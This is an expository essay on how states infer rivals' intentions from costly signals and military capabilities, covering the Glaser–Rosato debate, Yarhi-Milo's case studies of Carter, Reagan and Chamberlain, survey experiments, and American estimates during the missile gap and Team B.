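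Jervis thought the naval agreements of 1922 came close to letting each side defend itself without being able to attack the other. Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. This left Japan's fleet too small to defeat the Americans far from home, while the American fleet would have had trouble attacking Japan without fortified bases nearby. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as having enough strength for defense and too little for attack.

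Most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said between the wars that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Even fortifications can help an aggressor. The German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to protect its troops. A peaceful state may also want offensive weapons to retake lost territory, to help an ally, or because other ways of defending itself would be too expensive.

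Rosato cites the interwar disarmament talks as evidence that governments can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, but the talks only partly support this. Although they failed to produce a general definition, most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told the skeptics that there were clear cases on both sides even if nobody could draw an exact line. A government can learn something about a rival's intentions from the clear cases, but much less when the same means serve both attack and defense, as with most warships or a general-purpose AI model.

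Even when offensive and defensive weapons are clearly different, a state's choice between them is of limited help in judging its intentions. Yoder notes that if defensive weapons are the more efficient way to gain security, a peaceful state gives up nothing by buying only those, but many hostile states would buy them too. If offensive weapons are more efficient, a state that avoids them sends a stronger signal but is less safe, so even a peaceful state has reason to buy them.

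Observers can also draw the wrong conclusion. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60. The Japanese spokesman said his people would suspect that America wanted to keep the ability to attack. American naval officers privately agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's control of its own waters. Japan had good reason to worry about the ratio, although the Americans had not shown that they planned an attack.

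### Where Glaser and Kydd are right, and where Rosato is

Rosato published his article in *International Security* in the winter of 2014/15, and Glaser and colleagues replied in the same journal a year later. Much of their dispute depends on how reliable evidence of intentions has to be. In the invented example, there is still a one-in-seven chance that the rival is hostile after it accepts strict inspections. Rosato could fairly say that a great power shouldn't feel confident at those odds. Glaser could answer that the chance was one in two before the rival accepted inspections, and that such a large drop should often change policy.

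Whether a signal should change policy depends on how likely hostility must be to justify guarding against a rival. In the previous section's example, that threshold was about 33 percent when guarding was expensive and 5 percent when it was cheap. The inspections lower the chance of hostility to 14 percent, so they should persuade a government to stop guarding if guarding is expensive, but not if it is cheap. Rosato and Glaser could therefore agree on how much a signal reveals and still recommend different policies.

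Glaser and Kydd, who argue against assuming the worst, have the better argument. A rational state wouldn't treat every rival as certainly hostile, because that would mean ignoring information it could use without giving anything up. For this reason, Yoder and Haynes call offensive realism "demonstrably incoherent" as a theory of rational states, though they think it may describe how real leaders behave.

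Rosato's point that great powers seldom send strong signals also weakens the case less than it seems to. Suppose accepting inspections is so burdensome that only 6 percent of peaceful states and 1 percent of hostile ones do it. Acceptance still raises the government's belief that a state is peaceful from 0.5 to 0.86, because the ratio is still six to one. But refusal now lowers it only to 0.49, since nearly everyone refuses. The government would usually learn almost nothing, but it would learn a great deal when a state did accept. A government that treated refusal as proof of hostility would be making a serious mistake.

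Rosato's position is much stronger when the rival is growing more powerful. A hostile rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, because early aggression would provoke others to hold it back. Yoder cites China in the early 2000s, which had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order. Some American observers noted that even a China with hostile aims would have cooperated then, because cooperation kept its economy growing and helped it avoid containment. Patience, like cheating, makes hostile states accept inspections almost as often as peaceful ones, so acceptance reveals little.

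A peaceful rising state may also look hostile. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not tell whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade. Whatever the Americans intended to do once they were stronger, they could keep their tariffs high and leave Britain to pay for an open world economy. Yoder sees the same ambiguity in China's reluctance to pay for global public goods. Yoder and Haynes report that a rising state can still reassure others in later versions of Kydd's model, but this theoretical result does not make the signals easy to read in practice.

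Rosato is also right that a signal reveals only the plans of the people who send it. Japan's acceptance of the naval limits in 1922 may have been sincere, but it did not show what the government that went to war in 1941 would do. Repeated signals help with this. For example, inspectors who return every year can notice when a new government starts hiding things, while a state that scrapped its bombers 20 years ago may have changed its mind since.

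In the journal *Security Studies*, Mearsheimer raised a different objection to Glaser's book. He complained that its theory is normative, prescribing what states should do without explaining what they do, which makes it less useful as a guide to security in the real world. This is a weak criticism of Glaser's advice to a government reading signals, because advice can be good even if few people follow it. The objection matters more to a government considering whether to send a signal. Scrapping its bombers helps that government only if officials in the rival capital notice, believe what they see, and reason roughly as Glaser says they should.

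## What leaders and intelligence agencies have actually relied on

Mearsheimer complained that Glaser's theory tells states what to do without explaining how they actually behave. Yarhi-Milo studied how they behave, using her 30,000 documents and interviews with former officials. She examined how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union and how the British governments of the 1930s assessed Nazi Germany. She found that political leaders seldom inferred a rival's aims from its weapons, that intelligence agencies usually did, and that the two could disagree about the same country for a year or more.

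### The selective attention thesis and its rivals

Yarhi-Milo's selective attention thesis is that leaders and intelligence agencies attend to different evidence of intentions, depending on their beliefs and expertise. It combines one hypothesis about leaders with another about agencies.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's subjective credibility hypothesis holds that a signal's credibility depends on the leader receiving it, and especially on what that leader already believes. A president who distrusts a rival can dismiss a troop withdrawal as a trick or a way to save money, while a more trusting colleague takes it as a sign of good intentions. Leaders also have their own theories about what behavior reveals a rival's aims. Someone who thinks governments start wars to distract unhappy citizens will watch a rival's riots for signs of coming aggression, and someone who doesn't will ignore them. Leaders also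 give extra weight to vivid information, which is concrete, personal and emotionally involving. The main example is a private meeting with the rival's leader. Either leader could say most of what is said there whether or not it was true, but a president will remember it better than a table of missile numbers.

According to the organizational expertise hypothesis, intelligence agencies spend most of their effort on a rival's armed forces, because garrisons and large weapons are hard to hide and analysts can count them year after year. Nobody has a straightforward way to find out what a rival wants, so when a government asks, the agencies answer from what they know best. An agency may therefore judge by capabilities, as Mearsheimer would advise, simply because its expertise lies there.

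Yarhi-Milo tested these ideas against two explanations drawn from the theories in the previous sections. Under the capabilities thesis, officials infer a rival's aims from the size and growth of its forces, either because they assume the worst of any strong state or because they treat an arms build-up as a costly signal. Under the behavior thesis, they rely on other costly actions, of which she considered three kinds: joining or leaving binding institutions, intervening in weaker countries or withdrawing from them, and making or breaking arms control agreements. Her 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, adds a third explanation, in which officials judge a rival's aims by its military doctrine. According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, all three explanations assume that a state interprets the evidence as a single observer.

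An arms treaty helps separate the explanations because states sign it before they scrap the weapons. If officials change their minds at the signing and cite it as the reason, that supports the behavior thesis. If they change their minds only after the missiles are gone and cite the smaller arsenal, that supports the capabilities thesis. In each case, Yarhi-Milo checked when views changed and what reasons officials gave, then compared the leaders with the agencies.

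She also included cases that should favor the competing theses. Germany was militarily far weaker than Britain in the early 1930s but overtook it within a few years, so British leaders had good reason to infer German aims from German arms. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up a great deal in his concessions of 1987 and 1988, so the behavior thesis should easily explain American views of him.

### Carter, Brzezinski and Vance

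Carter took office in 1977 hoping for good relations with Moscow. American officials agreed that Soviet forces were growing and improving, and intelligence agencies estimated that by 1980 or 1981 Soviet missiles would be able to destroy about four fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. The Soviet Union also intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980. Most were minor or covert interventions, but it used its own forces directly in Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

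On February 17, 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent President Carter a table that classified Soviet conduct as benign, neutral or malignant. He left out Soviet military strength, although the build-up would have helped his argument that Moscow was becoming more dangerous. In another report he told Carter that Soviet programs were going beyond what deterrence required, but added that "we do not know why the Soviets are doing this." He thought the weapons mattered for American security whatever the reason for them, but did not use them as evidence of Soviet aims.

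Brzezinski, Carter and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance then drew different conclusions from the same events. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out the Somali army in early 1978, Brzezinski saw this as part of a larger Soviet plan, while Vance saw the Soviets exploiting an opportunity within the bounds of acceptable competition. Carter became more suspicious but still thought the Soviets were opportunistic. In 1979, reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused panic in Washington until officials realized that it had been there since 1962. Brzezinski took the brigade as further evidence of expansion, but Carter and Vance were not convinced.

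Carter said in January 1980 that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the month before had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office. One reason he gave was that sending massive forces into an independent, nonaligned country was a radical departure from Soviet policy since the Second World War. The invasion also offended him personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna in June 1979 and believed they had reached an understanding. When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. Vance had the same news, but he called the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive and continued to see the Soviets as opportunistic.

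The invasion of Afghanistan was both costly and vivid, so Carter's reaction alone can't show which quality mattered more. Vance's reaction is more useful because it shows that even members of the same cabinet could interpret an invasion by tens of thousands of troops differently.

The intelligence agencies, by contrast, tended to judge Soviet aims by Soviet military strength. Most National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union, which set out the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, concerned its weapons. In 1978, two years after an outside panel called Team B had accused the agencies of misreading Soviet aims, an estimate forecast that Moscow would stay assertive as long as it saw its own strength rising and the West's declining. A 1980 estimate predicted that Soviet foreign policy would grow more aggressive as the Soviet military advantage grew. The CIA and the State Department's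 intelligence bureau thought the Soviets were opportunistic, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services' own agencies thought they were expansionist. But agencies that rated Soviet forces more highly also tended to see Soviet aims as more hostile, and the estimates hardly ever cited Soviet interventions as evidence of those aims.

These estimates fit the capabilities thesis as well as they fit the organizational expertise hypothesis, but the comparison with the White House favors Yarhi-Milo's account. If the military balance were simply the natural basis for judging the Soviets, Brzezinski, the most suspicious of the three men, should have used it too. Instead, he complained that the agencies were weak on politics and gave the president little help in working out what the Soviets were trying to do. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, partly agreed.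 He later said that when he briefed Carter, he had to allow that the president, having met Brezhnev, might understand him better than Turner did.

### Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger

Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and still thought it expansionist in early 1987. In Moscow in May 1988 he said the phrase belonged to another era, and he agreed that the Cold War was over.

At the time, the American defense establishment believed that the Soviets were still modernizing their nuclear forces and that the Warsaw Pact had the advantage over NATO in nearly every category of forces, so it did not think Soviet military power was shrinking. American intelligence agencies judged that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which took effect in June 1988, left the Soviet ability to fight a nuclear war intact. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced large cuts to Soviet conventional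 forces, but American estimates of the balance changed only in late 1989, once the cuts had begun.

Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had therefore changed their minds before anyone told them of a significant fall in Soviet military strength. This is the best evidence in the three cases against the capabilities thesis, and it weakens Rosato and Mearsheimer's argument that the rivalry ended because the Soviet Union lost the means to sustain it. They can still argue that the decline explains why Gorbachev made concessions, but it doesn't explain well why Reagan believed him, since the agencies also knew about Soviet economic trouble and took it as a reason to distrust the concessions.

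Reagan and Shultz pointed to two developments in 1988. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan that spring, which Shultz saw as a break with the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow's claimed right to intervene wherever communist rule in its bloc was in danger. Gorbachev also proposed competitive elections, secret ballots, term limits and an independent judiciary. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposals "nothing short of revolutionary in the Soviet context." Mark Haas, who argues that leaders judge other states by their ideology, likewise concluded that most American leaders believed Gorbachev's liberal commitments only after he proposed democratic institutions. Yarhi-Milo thinks nobody can separate the effects of the new ideology and the new institutions in this case, because they changed together.

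Reagan also relied on evidence that a theorist of costly signals would discount. He met Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and 1988 and wrote that the chemistry between them had produced "something very close to a friendship." He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them received exit permits, he counted this among the "real deeds" he was seeing from Moscow. The Soviet state gave up very little by granting a few exit permits. Shultz trusted a private assurance from the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. The last troops left in February 1989, some months later than Shevardnadze had said.

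Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense until 1987, did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its long-term aggressive aims. He may have started with stronger suspicions than Reagan or Shultz. He had also spent less time with the Soviet leaders, and he thought Gorbachev's continued belief in communism revealed more than his actions did. Yarhi-Milo lists these as possible explanations without choosing one.

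The agencies' view was closer to Weinberger's. From 1985 to 1987 they judged that Gorbachev wanted calmer relations with the West to preserve Soviet military power and slow American rearmament. In a special estimate in 1986, they attributed his diplomacy mainly to fear of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. In late 1987 they still thought he was pursuing the old goals behind a friendlier manner. They revised this view only in mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz did, and only in part. In an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, they still described the Soviet alliance's intentions as hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

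Shultz had little confidence in this work and clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates of the CIA. Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016, *Q&A*) that leaders sitting across the table from a rival come to think of themselves as intelligence analysts. She called this method highly biased, and the British case shows how it can go wrong.

### Chamberlain and the Chiefs of Staff

After Germany left the League of Nations and the disarmament talks in 1933, most British leaders thought Hitler wanted limited changes in Central and Eastern Europe and the return of some colonies. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was more alarmed. In April 1934 he urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves," and by mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in Eastern Europe soon. He relied on Germany's past conduct, Hitler's writings, the militarization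 of German society, and the speeches and broadcasts Germans heard every day.

Vansittart could use German leaders' statements as evidence because some were more revealing than others. Hitler could easily reassure British ministers whether or not he meant it, but a peaceful government would have had much less reason than a hostile one to spend years preparing its own people for war.

Vansittart's colleagues relied more on the assurances. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, in breach of the Versailles treaty, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, concluded that Germany could no longer be trusted to keep its agreements, but Neville Chamberlain, then in the Cabinet, saw no wider aims in the move. Chamberlain became prime minister in 1937, and when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 he told his colleagues that Hitler wanted to bring Germans into the Reich and would not want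 the whole of Czechoslovakia.

Sir Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, had proposed something close to a test of German intentions. In July 1937 he wrote that he would not believe Germany had aggressive plans against Britain unless it broke the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the size of its fleet relative to Britain's. This was a sensible kind of test, since a breach would have been public and damaging to Germany. But Hitler could expand without breaking the agreement, and he renounced it only in April 1939, after he had taken Austria and most of Czechoslovakia.

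In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, and Chamberlain flew to Germany to meet him. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that despite the hardness in Hitler's face, he had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." He told ministers that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler, and that the crucial question was whether Hitler was telling the truth about wanting only racial unity. Some of his colleagues replied that Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Later that month Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, turned against the German demands, and Chamberlain called his change of view a "horrible blow."

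That winter, intelligence reports suggested that Hitler was considering an attack in the West. Most of the Cabinet began to doubt that his plans were limited, but Chamberlain preferred Henderson's reports, which rested partly on Hitler's own assurances. Chamberlain changed his mind only when Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. The occupation was a costly action, the first time Hitler had used these methods against non-Germans, and it broke a promise he had made to Chamberlain personally. Chamberlain then told the Cabinet that it could not rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders.

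The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three armed services, judged Germany mainly by its armaments. When they discussed German intentions, they mostly asked when the German forces would be strong enough for war.

| Date of the assessment | Source | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| November 1937 | Chiefs of Staff | The German army unlikely to think itself strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40 |
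| April 1938 | Chiefs of Staff | Germany not prepared for war before January 1942 |
| November 1938 | British military attaché in Berlin | War likely in autumn 1939, when German forces would be at peak efficiency |

Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939, so the attaché was right about the date. The Chiefs' estimate of April 1938 was more than two years out, an error they could have made even if they had counted Germany's divisions correctly. The date when a rival's forces will be ready predicts when war will start only if its leader will wait until then. The Chiefs assumed that Hitler was a cautious planner, which was a judgment about his intentions even though it appeared in a military estimate. Like Chamberlain, they also doubted during the Sudetenland crisis that he wanted all of Czechoslovakia.

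Chamberlain came to trust Hitler, and Reagan to trust Gorbachev, after forming equally favorable impressions of them in private. Hitler and Gorbachev had opposite plans, so a leader's favorable impression is weak evidence for others of what a rival intends. Reagan's confidence was better founded because he also had the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and an arms treaty to go on, whereas Chamberlain had seen Hitler break a series of treaties.

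### When a capability estimate contains its own conclusion

Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning in the American estimates. The agencies relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions, and they didn't always recognize this. The flaw matters for anyone who thinks capabilities are the safer evidence.

Suppose, for example, that analysts have counted 100 of a rival's missiles and have to forecast its arsenal in ten years. They know its factories could build 50 to 300 more by then. If they assume the rival wants superiority, they forecast 400 missiles, and if they assume it wants parity, they forecast 150. Later, a second group of analysts reads the higher forecast, calculates that the rival would need only 150 missiles for defense, and concludes that it wants superiority. That conclusion repeats the first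 group's assumption and adds no evidence about the rival's aims.

Weapons can count as evidence of a rival's aims, as the previous section explained, but only if analysts have observed them. If analysts have observed 100 missiles and forecast 400, the forecast should not change their estimate of how likely the rival is to be hostile.

The error also distorts Singer's formula. Suppose analysts who put a rival's intent at 0.4 project its capability at 4, and analysts who put its intent at 0.8 project its capability at 8. The first group calculates a threat of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The second calculates 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is four times as large even though its estimate of intent is only twice as high.

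Something like this probably contributed to the agencies' slow response to Gorbachev. They overestimated Soviet nuclear forces and defense spending in the 1980s, and Yarhi-Milo considers this an important reason why they overstated Soviet hostility. The CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis grew concerned that projections of future Soviet weapons were too high, and Douglas MacEachin, a senior analyst, wrote to his superiors about them in April 1986. Comparing old forecasts with what the Soviets had since built would have shown whether the assumptions were wrong, but this kind of check is possible only when outsiders can eventually count a rival's weapons.

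Judging a rival by its capabilities is therefore less neutral than it appears whenever an estimate covers the future or things analysts can't see. Such estimates rely partly on a judgment of the rival's intentions, and policymakers who read only the final number won't know this.

### How much the three cases can settle

All three cases show Western democracies judging dictatorships. Yarhi-Milo chose them largely because nondemocratic governments have not released enough records to show what their leaders and analysts thought. Her findings are therefore a better, though still rough, guide to how Washington reads Beijing than to how Beijing reads Washington. Global Policy suggests that if the pattern holds, American leaders may not have relied mainly on intelligence estimates of China's forces to judge its aims, but nobody can check this conjecture until the archives open.

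She did not ask who judged correctly, because that would have required establishing what German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be. Her evidence shows only that Reagan and Chamberlain both used the method, though readers can easily take her account of Reagan as praise for personal diplomacy and her account of Chamberlain as a warning against it.

The British case is also weak evidence about intelligence agencies. The Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff may have focused on military capabilities because that was their job. Yarhi-Milo accepts that this rules out firm conclusions about how the Chiefs inferred Hitler's long-term intentions. The American agencies were responsible for assessing intentions, so the two Cold War cases are better tests. But for those cases she relied on coordinated estimates, which may hide the reasoning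 of individual analysts.

Yarhi-Milo found little support for the objection that officials simply say what suits their departments. On that account, Weinberger needed a threat because he ran the Pentagon, and Vance needed negotiations because he ran the State Department. But both men defended their views long after they had left office, and in Britain the diplomats at the Foreign Office were more alarmed about Germany than the military chiefs were.

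A harder objection is that the thesis is difficult to tell apart from ordinary reasoning under uncertainty. Two rational people can weigh the same evidence differently if they disagree about how likely a hostile state would have been to produce it. If Weinberger thought a hostile but nearly bankrupt Soviet Union would also have signed the missile treaty, the signature gave him no reason to change his mind. Yarhi-Milo thinks some leaders fail to learn even from evidence they should find informative, but archives rarely record how likely an official thought a rival's action would be if the rival were hostile and if it were not. She also concedes that her hypothesis can predict which leaders are more likely to change their minds, but not when they will. This makes the thesis hard to refute with a few historical cases.

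Realists can object that Yarhi-Milo's article covers what leaders believed and deliberately leaves out what their states then did. Britain went on rearming after the Munich agreement of September 1938, while Chamberlain still trusted Hitler's word. As explained earlier, a government can think a rival is probably peaceful and still guard against it if the burden is small enough. Yarhi-Milo agrees that German rearmament alerted British leaders to the danger and limited their choices. Capabilities may therefore influence policy more than they influence beliefs about intentions. Mearsheimer's theory explains what states buy better than what their leaders think, since none of the leaders Yarhi-Milo studied judged a rival's aims from its weapons alone.

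### Experiments with hawks and doves

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by showing the same signal to many people whose views they have already measured. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) did this in two survey experiments on members of the American public, using the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to become more trusting were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart.

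This is surprising given the arithmetic of the previous section. Suppose a dove puts the chance that a rival is peaceful at 0.6 and a hawk puts it at 0.2, and the rival takes an action six times as likely to come from a peaceful state. If both accept that ratio, the dove moves to 0.9 and the hawk to 0.6, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3. If the hawk thinks a hostile state would have acted the same way, he stays at 0.2 and the gap grows to 0.7. These numbers are invented, but Kertzer and colleagues found the second kind of pattern. They attribute it to people's tendency to accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss the rest. A government trying to reassure a suspicious rival may therefore persuade only the officials who already wanted better relations.

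Elected politicians show a similar division. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands, Fearon's two kinds of costly signal, both made a state look more resolved to the politicians and to the public. But politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy more than their military or political experience. The average effect supports Fearon, while the variation among politicians supports the subjective credibility hypothesis.

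Resolve is a state's willingness to carry out its threats, while its intentions include whether it wants to make threats at all. People seem to find signs of hostility easier to believe than signs of goodwill. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on American attitudes, mobilizing a small part of an army was enough to be seen as a credible act of aggression, but removing even a large part did not seem conciliatory. If officials react the same way, the peaceful state in Kydd's model has to give up more than the model suggests before others notice its goodwill.

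A large experiment on groups, which Kertzer published in 2025 with Carly Wayne and two other colleagues, gives little reason to expect leaders' advisers to correct one another's mistakes. Groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and they changed their estimates less when new information arrived. In small groups, first impressions may count for more than any later signal. Kertzer and three co-authors also studied 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They found that presidents chose conflict more often when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views, so Vance had some reason to worry about Brzezinski's influence on Carter.

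Most of these experiments use ordinary citizens, who never have to live with the consequences of a wrong guess. The Knesset study is reassuring here, as is Kertzer's analysis of 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, which found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. But a survey lasts a few minutes, while Reagan had three years and four summits to change his mind. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence that hawks never learn from a long series of signals than that hawks and doves read a single signal differently.

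In 2024, Kertzer also published a survey experiment with Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, conducted in China and the United States. Respondents in both countries reasoned in ways that can produce a security dilemma, and the Chinese respondents did so more strongly. Asking respondents to consider the other side's point of view, a common remedy, changed the policies they preferred but often made them favor escalation.

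## How states estimated rival programs they could not see

An intelligence agency can judge a rival by its forces only if it can find them. When it can't, it still has to estimate their size, and the estimate often depends on what its analysts think the rival wants. Yarhi-Milo found this circular reasoning in American estimates of the Soviet Union. Historians can now use declassified estimates and official inquiries to compare guesses with what rivals actually had in four cases: the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the Team B exercise of 1976, the Soviet biological weapons program after 1972, and Iraq in 2002–03.

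### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts could follow the missile tests by radar and by intercepting the missiles' signals. But they couldn't see whether the Soviets were producing the missile in quantity or building launch sites, because foreigners could not visit most of the country and American U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of it.

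In December 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate, *SNIE 11-10-57*, that the Soviet ICBM program might already be a "crash" effort. They defined a substantial force as 500 missiles and noted that the number was arbitrary. They used it again in an August 1958 estimate, published by the U.S. State Department as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which said the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In a footnote, the agencies explained that they had chosen both numbers to give some measure of capacity, not to predict what Moscow would build. They had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs.

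These figures described only what the Soviet Union could do if it made the effort, but readers could easily mistake them for a forecast. In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could have three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), a history written for the CIA, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev's boast was weak evidence of a large force, since a leader with four missiles had at least as much reason to make it as a leader with 400.

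In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile test flights by the following July. By late August 1959 the Soviets had made only 15, and the panel concluded that they were working at a deliberate pace. The agencies then had to estimate how many missiles Moscow would choose to build, and they based the estimate on what they thought Moscow wanted the missiles for.

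In a February 1960 estimate, published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, U.S. intelligence agencies called their judgment of Soviet force goals the "critical feature." They calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases. Even then, American submarines, protected missiles and bombers already in the air would strike back, so the agencies doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for a crash program. They thought the Soviets would want enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent, which they estimated at 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. The head of Air Force intelligence had the same test data but believed the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority." He agreed with the others about 1961 but projected far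 more launchers for later years.

| Middle of the year | Joint projection, February 1960 | Air Force projection | Launchers the Soviets actually had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The joint projection for 1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Air Force and the other agencies differed little about the near future, but they disagreed more the further ahead they looked, because they had less evidence and relied more on their views of Soviet aims.

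In January 1960 the new secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why the method had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, replied that his analysts also had more evidence than before. The change improved the estimates, since even the inflated projection for 1961 was much closer to the truth than the earlier figure of 500. In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, suggested the sensible compromise of printing both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had.

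Meanwhile, American intelligence could not find the Soviet missiles. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of the projected size would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and no one had seen signs of activity on that scale. Air Force officers replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. On May 1 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included two suspected sites that later proved to be real, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

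U.S. intelligence agencies admitted in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, dated August 1960, that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site. They still offered three projections for mid-1963: 200 launchers from the Army and Navy, 400 from CIA Director Allen Dulles and 700 from the Air Force. The head of Army intelligence objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. He was right that the estimates were too high. But a failed search is strong evidence only if it would probably have found something, and the United States had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

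Reconnaissance satellites changed this from August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that Khrushchev's great missile force was a hoax. The Soviets had deployed very few of their first ICBMs while they developed a better one, because the first could not be kept fueled for long and needed enormous support facilities. According to a 1961 memorandum published by the U.S. State Department, the agencies had based their earlier figure of 50 to 100 launchers on a belief that deployment had been fairly steady for several years.

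*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate dated September 21 and published by the U.S. State Department, cut the estimated number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. By then the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where launch sites were most likely. They projected 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the Soviets had 91. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and about 250 in mid-1963.

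### Team B

By the mid-1970s satellites had made Soviet missile silos fairly easy to count, but the images could not show what the weapons were for or how large the force would become. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought US intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet progress, and in August 1975 their chairman asked President Gerald Ford for a competing analysis. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976. The board and Bush set up three outside teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. The objectives team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, is the one people usually mean by Team B.

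Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), argued that US intelligence agencies concentrated on "hard data" from technical collection and neglected Soviet doctrine, history and political aims. Team B said the agencies also assumed, without noticing, that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, an error it called "mirror-imaging." Because Americans mostly regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the agencies supposed that Moscow wanted nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence. Team B thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority in every branch of arms. It also warned that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

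Part of this criticism was sound. The team complained that the agencies had written, without giving evidence, that Soviet leaders regarded superiority as an unrealistic goal. An estimate that looks like a count of weapons can hide a judgment about a rival's aims, as the missile projections did. *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's later look back at its work on the Soviet Union, also puts aims first, calling Soviet intentions the "fundamental element" of threat assessment and ranking military forces second, though still crucial.

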